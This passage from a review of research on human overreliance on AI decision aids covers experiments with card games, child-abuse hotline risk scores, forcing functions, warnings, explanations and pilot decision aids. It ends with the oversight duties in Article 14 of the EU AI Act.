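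### The card-guessing experiment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with a card game. They recruited 703 people, 302 of whom only provided data for recalibrating the AI. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess.

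The AI was calibrated by design and gave the same probabilities in three of the four groups, each of about 100 people. The experimenters changed its alignment with the players by choosing which cards to show. In the least aligned group, the game tended to show black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's probability implied, and red cards when it was blacker. In that group's worst case, the chance of red was 20 percentage points lower in one set of rounds than in another, even though the player and the AI were both at least as confident of red in the first set. The largest such gap was 6 points in the group that saw an unbiased selection, and 10 points in a group whose cards exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure.

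When players' first guess was the worse bet for the pile, the two better-aligned groups ended with the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. The fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the least aligned group, but with probabilities recalibrated for the players' own confidence. Its players chose the better bet only about 2 percentage points more often than the least aligned group, and the evidence for this gain was strong only for rounds in which the first guess was already right.

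Alignment may not explain the whole 15-point difference. If the AI gave red 54% when the pile was only 46% red, its figure supported a wrong guess of red. Players in the least aligned group would probably have made that guess anyway, because the game showed them extra red cards. The other biased group would have seen extra black cards. The AI may have corrected fewer mistakes in the least aligned group partly because its errors matched theirs more often. The best score players could reach with a natural policy also barely differed between the groups, so the limit in the 2023 theorem can explain little of the result.

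### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a computer fault created conditions that researchers could not ethically have created on purpose. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a program has helped with that decision by showing the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. It uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another call, and displays the highest score. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

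Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the program had been calculating some scores from wrong data, because certain database searches had returned zeros when the records contained something else. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

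The workers used the tool. Before they had it, they sent investigators in 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards in 71%. But their decisions followed the corrected scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the displayed ones.

The workers were especially good at recognising scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent investigators in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and in about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% in the second, which is some evidence that the workers were right about the families as well as the scores.

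Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, compared with about 45% of cases overall. They were therefore less likely to follow a wrong flag, but it still made them more likely to investigate. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain some of this. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that workers recognised overestimates.

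A corrected score is still only a prediction, and some of the 57% may have deserved an investigation for reasons the program could not take into account. The study also analyzed past events rather than a planned experiment, so it cannot establish why the workers did as well as they did.

### Why professionals may do better

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the original records, which were correct even when the program had read them as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The lack of explanations for the scores may have helped too, because a summary of the program's data might have discouraged workers from opening the records.

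Online participants usually have no comparable second source to consult. Someone who is unsure whether a street is in Chicago can only look at the photograph again. Real consequences may also make a call worker more careful than a participant who stands to lose a few cents.

Knowledge of the subject can also help. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 online participants to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures (*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*). Participants who saw only the AI's ranked suggestions were right 52% of the time, compared with 57% for those who also saw a probability for each suggestion. Those who said they knew more about the subject were appropriately less confident when they saw the probabilities. But participants rated their own knowledge, and neither group did better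 on average than the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time.

The X-ray experiment showed that professional status is not enough by itself. The radiologists had mostly the same evidence as the AI, whereas the hotline workers had evidence that the program lacked or had misread.

### Learning from experience

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired after the tool arrived, who had never made the decisions without it, would catch as many errors. No later study in this group answers that directly, but two 2026 papers examine how people might learn to correct a machine by using it.

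Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the outcome, 50 times over. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the confidence figure. The AI was right half the time in every group:

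| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Most people learned to correct confidence figures that were too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct, and 44% of the people shown it were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

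Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model, in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence into a belief about its accuracy:

log odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence.

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each round, the person adjusts both according to how far their belief was from the outcome. At first, participants treated a stated 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, the average values of b and w imply that participants treated a stated 60% as about 70% at the start and about 30% by the end, when they still treated 80% as a sign that the AI was probably right.

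This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment with city photographs, but the task was far easier to learn. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal player would have scored 97%. In the overconfident version, the AI was almost never right at 60% and usually right at 80%. Participants also saw about 25 right and 25 wrong answers within minutes. A forecaster whose model gives 3% when the true chance is 8% would see no event after 92% of those forecasts, and might need years to notice the error. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

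In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show mathematically that alignment can make this kind of learning faster. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI can show 12 different probabilities. Without alignment, she may have to learn the best decision separately for all 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of her confidence. Using data from two earlier experiments, the team found that a computer learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better when alignment was imperfect, provided a weaker form of it held.

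The proof assumes that the learner finds out what would have happened under either decision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for some decisions. A tornado forecaster usually finds out, because a warning does not change the storm, but an air traffic controller who turns an aircraft often does not learn what would have happened on its original course.

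## Designs meant to reduce overreliance, and how they tested

People can learn a machine's faults from experience, but this may take years where dangerous events are rare. Designers have therefore tried to reduce overreliance by changing what users see and when they see it. Most of the tests used volunteers with little at stake, but one included loan specialists and another included airline pilots.

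### Judgement first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. The simplest version for AI hides the AI's answer until the user has given their own. A user who has already committed to an answer should want to know why the AI's is different.

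In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs on 199 American online workers, using photographs of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Each participant tried two designs. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Each forcing design made participants either decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

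| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance in the choice of ingredient to remove. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that deciding first works better than waiting.

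Forcing also barely changed accuracy over all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the improvement on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by about five percentage points. It rose by one point, which implies that participants' accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. They seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. In a warning service, whether that helps would depend on the machine's typical errors. If it mostly misses tornadoes, forecasters who resist it will catch some of them but issue a few needless warnings. Resisting a machine that mostly raises false alarms will lead forecasters to reject some correct warnings along with the false ones.

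Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a service that chose software by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who were judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

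A tornado forecaster with ten minutes available could tolerate a 30-second wait, but it would be far too long for a conflict alert, which a controller and a pilot need at least 20 seconds to act on. Judging first adds almost no work where people already do their own analysis, as the Pittsburgh and Swiss forecasters do, but a forecaster watching a dozen storms cannot record a new judgement of each one before every update.

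Forcing also does little to prevent errors of omission, because the extra step begins only when the system issues an alert. To catch the events an alarm misses, people would also have to judge the cases where it stays silent. The hypothetical tornado alarm stayed silent for 9,425 storms, 20 of which produced tornadoes. If forecasters examined a random 5% of those storms, they would review about 470 and find one missed tornado on average. That might keep them in practice, but it would catch few of the alarm's misses.

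*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method, which uses software to protect the person's first judgement. The user lists the answers that seem possible, and the AI responds with its own list. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may drop a correct answer the user had listed, and another on how often it may fail to supply one the user had missed. The software adjusts the AI's lists as the true answers come in, and the researchers prove that both rates stay within their limits over time, however the user behaves. When people tried the method on picture puzzles, tighter or looser limits changed their accuracy in the expected direction.

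Those limits are averages over all cases, which is a problem for rare events. A 1% limit on dropping correct answers would permit 100 such errors in 10,000 storms. If 100 of the storms produced tornadoes, the AI could wrongly rule out a tornado in all 100 without exceeding the limit. A weather service would need a separate limit for storms that produce tornadoes.

### Stating the risk of error

In three experiments with 616 participants in all, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several versions of a short warning about the AI's mistakes. Participants used pictures of tissue samples to decide whether imaginary patients had an imaginary disease, following a simple rule such as whether the sample contained more dark cells than light ones. An AI advised most of them on the first 60 samples, and its errors always went in the same direction. Everyone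 then judged 25 more samples alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

In the first experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some read neither. Those who read the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. Earlier results were mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues in which the choice of wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid. In later studies by Kim and Song, either wording made people less willing to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between the two.

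The second experiment replaced the figures with a general message that AI can make errors and be biased, which also reduced the bias participants picked up. The third added a group that worked without AI. The message again helped somewhat, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

That comparison put the AI at a disadvantage, because people had done well without help on a similar task in an earlier study, leaving little for a biased assistant to improve. Tornado forecasting is much harder, so a model might improve forecasters' warnings overall even if they sometimes followed its mistakes.

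An overall error rate would also be a poor way to caution users of a warning system. The imaginary tornado alarm is wrong only about 5% of the time, but 86% of its alarms are false, so giving forecasters the overall rate would badly mislead them. They need separate error rates for when the system sounds an alarm and when it doesn't.

Cautioning people about an AI can also make them rely on it too little. In the experiment with city photographs, people who learned that their AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct advice as well as more of its errors. The medical experiments gave each person 85 samples, so they cannot show whether a message still works after a forecaster has seen it on every shift for a year.

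In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people who could consult an AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying them for each correct answer and giving them feedback did not remove this pattern, and neither did time pressure. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after errors.

### Showing reasons

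An AI's explanations can help users spot bad reasoning, depending on how hard the reasons are to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people guessed professions from short biographies. Explanations reduced overreliance when the biographies were easy, but became less effective as the biographies got harder.

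Showing people an AI's reasoning can also lead them to neglect what only they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. The correct decision depended on a candidate's ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer.

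For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the last 20, the participants saw it and the AI did not, and the experimenters told them so. They were now in the position of a forecaster who has heard from a spotter when the model has not. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of its reasoning:

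| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two stages | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. A single line of argument was about as persuasive as three. Every participant had decided first, but this did not prevent the effect.

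"Crowds out" is a strong term for a difference of two or three points. Participants who saw the reasoning still gained at least four-fifths as much from the personality rating as those who did not. Part of the difference arose because the reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first stage, when the AI was the better judge and following it was sensible. The result is still a good reason for care with a tornado model that gives explanations, because a fluent account of why the rotation looks weak may be entirely correct and still leave out what a spotter reported by phone.

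A machine can instead describe where it tends to fail. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a program on an AI's past mistakes so that it could sort new cases into groups in which the AI had done well or badly. The AI predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 and was right 80% of the time. Its 272 human partners judged 40 people each and learned the right answer after every one:

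| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses helped, but showing an ordinary confidence figure helped at least as much. The comparison with unaided people is less reliable than the others because the team recruited the unaided group separately.

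When the AI was wrong, both kinds of figure made participants less likely to follow it if the figure was low and more likely to follow it if the figure was high. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a misleadingly high figure. Either display takes a second or two to read, which suits an urgent warning, but a model's record in "similar storms" is weak evidence if there have been only a handful of them.

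### Showing less

A forecaster who misjudges a model's probabilities may make better decisions with less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing only the range a probability falls in instead of the exact figure. The simplest version has two ranges, above and below a threshold.

Suppose again that a warning costs 1 and an unwarned tornado 20, which puts the threshold at 5%. The model is calibrated, but the forecaster distrusts it and mentally halves every probability she gets from it:

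| Model's probability | Storms | Tornadoes | Her belief, given the exact figure | Her belief, told only "above 5%" or "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 1% | 1% |
| 8% | 150 | 12 | 4% | 8% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 20% | 8% |

With the exact figures, she warns only for the 50 storms at 40%, because she halves the 8% for the other 150 to 4%, which is below her threshold. With the simpler signal, she knows that 16% of the storms above 5% produce tornadoes (32 out of 200). She halves that to 8%, which is still above her threshold, and warns for all 200. The 150 extra warnings cost 150 and avoid losses of 240. The simpler signal helps because averaging the 8% storms with the 40% storms gives a figure high enough to offset her distrust.

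The exact figure becomes useful again when the forecaster has evidence of her own. If a spotter's reassuring report cuts the odds of a tornado to a third of what they were, a forecaster who sees the exact figures should lower 8% to about 3% and 40% to about 18%, and warn only for the storms at 40%. A forecaster who knows only that the figure is above 5% cannot tell these storms apart. Even if she weighs the evidence perfectly, her estimate falls from 16% to about 6%, and she warns for all of them.

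Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the user's private evidence, and the user misjudges the AI's evidence, some binary signal always works better than the exact probability. Designers seldom know the user's evidence. When they don't, the theory puts the best cutoff for a binary signal near the point where the AI's evidence alone would justify acting, which is the 5% threshold in the example. This cutoff is the best among binary signals, but it isn't guaranteed to work better than the exact probability.

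In one experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors decided whether to approve simplified versions of real loan applications. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's estimated probability of repayment, and the rest saw only whether that probability was above a fixed threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants earned the same for each correct approval and rejection, so in theory 50% was the best threshold. Those given the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those shown the exact probability and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those shown the exact probability.

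However, this experiment tested a way to reduce underreliance. The specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's prediction, so the best policy was to follow the 50% signal every time. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible score, leaving the specialists about 6 points below it. A forecaster with a spotter on the phone, by contrast, may have information that the model lacks. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal and co-workers found no benefit from less detailed signals when online volunteers checked facts.

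Dreyfuss and Hoong describe another version, proposed by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which the AI makes a recommendation when its prediction is extreme and withholds it when the case is uncertain. It is meant for people who expect extra blame if they overrule the machine and turn out to be wrong, a concern many forecasters and doctors would recognise.

A yes/no signal is quick to read and suits a service with one fixed decision. The Berlin experiments with graded alarms found that an on/off alarm with a well-chosen threshold could outperform more detailed ones. But a 5% threshold for public warnings doesn't help a concert organiser who should evacuate only above 30%, so a service with many users would need to produce several signals or keep the probability available.

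### Calling for attention or prescribing an action

An alert can also mark a decision as important without saying what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, and call an alert that also prescribes what to do an action signal. They compared the two in full games of chess played by about 300 people, including 36 titled masters, from 55 countries. At certain critical moments, the players saw the best move, a notice that the moment was critical, or nothing.

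Both signals improved play overall. The action signal helped more with the current move, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves. Poulidis and colleagues think that players who are given a move put less effort into understanding the position, and are then unprepared to continue from it. The attention signal also improved later moves. Expert players got more than 70% of the action signal's benefit from the attention signal alone, while novices got less.

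Chess favours action signals because the computer's advice is almost always right. If a warning system's advice is often wrong, an attention signal has the further advantage of containing no wrong answer to follow. But the user needs time and some expertise to act on it. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals for cases such as an imminent mid-air collision, where a pilot has to turn at once. A tornado forecaster with several minutes can do more with a notice that one storm among many needs a closer look.

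The wording on the screen does not determine how people interpret an alert. A nurse in Nevada, for example, took a sepsis alert as an order to give fluids. Users may also relax when the system gives no alert, however they interpret the alerts it does give.

### Supporting the analysis and not the verdict

Zhang objects to giving users a finished recommendation. They then have the added task of checking a conclusion they had no part in reaching, and they may check less carefully as they get used to the system. In one of his experiments, 47 people classified 50 biographies with an AI's help, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In both groups, overreliance rose and decisions became faster over time, so fatigue from a long session was probably not the only cause.

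His alternative is to help with the work that leads up to the decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tried this with 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots faced three emergencies in which they had to divert to another airport. All of them had a table of nearby airports, with facts such as flying time, weather and runway length. One group had only the table. A second also received ranked recommendations. For a third, the system instead highlighted possible problems in the table, before and during the emergency. The fourth had the same highlights, plus recommendations once the emergency began.

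In the final scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover. The system took no account of traffic, and Hanover was filling up with other diverted flights. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted how many chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

| Version | Pilots who overrelied |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
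| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations did significantly worse than the plain table, but the evidence that highlights are safer than recommendations is much weaker. If the version with both were no safer than the one with recommendations alone, chance would produce a difference as large as six against three about 16% of the time.

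Highlights could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, even though Berlin was a good option. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runway, while several with the highlights found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. An aid that makes no recommendation can still influence people's decisions by what it emphasises.

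Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations than with highlights. After an engine failure, pilots with highlights decided 99 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, and pilots with recommendations 85 seconds sooner. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both aids were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this is weak. Pilots with both aids had often picked an airport in advance, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while those with recommendations alone had to start by checking the recommendation.

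Pilots generally liked the highlights, and one felt "that I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". Eleven of the 32 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the greatest benefit was having all the information in one place, which required no AI.

This approach suits warnings with a long quiet period before a short crisis. A forecaster who has followed the highlighted changes in a storm for an hour has already done much of the analysis before having to decide. The approach helps less when someone first sees the case as the alarm sounds, but even then a machine can suggest the next check instead of a conclusion. Zhang describes a redesigned sepsis tool that suggests laboratory tests to reduce the uncertainty about a patient. A tornado model could similarly flag the storms for which calling a spotter would be most informative.

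### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. It singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as most warning aids do.

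The Act requires that awareness of automation bias be made possible, but it does not prescribe a method. Vicente and Matute complain that legislation does not define adequate human supervision. A general caution on the screen would be the simplest way to raise awareness, but in their third experiment such a message gave only some protection. The nurse in Nevada had the competence to oversee the system but not the authority, and the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have both, along with the necessary training.

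Whether a warning system counts as high-risk depends on its use. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover missile warning. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that sorts emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or prioritises emergency patients. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Weather and avalanche warnings are not on the list, so the duty would probably not apply to a tornado model unless it were part of a listed system, such as one for closing roads. Sepsis alerts could also count as high-risk if they are medical devices that an outside body has to assess. Air traffic systems come mainly under separate aviation rules.

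Providers originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved these deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The law may therefore not require a European hospital's sepsis alert to help doctors guard against automation bias until August 2028.
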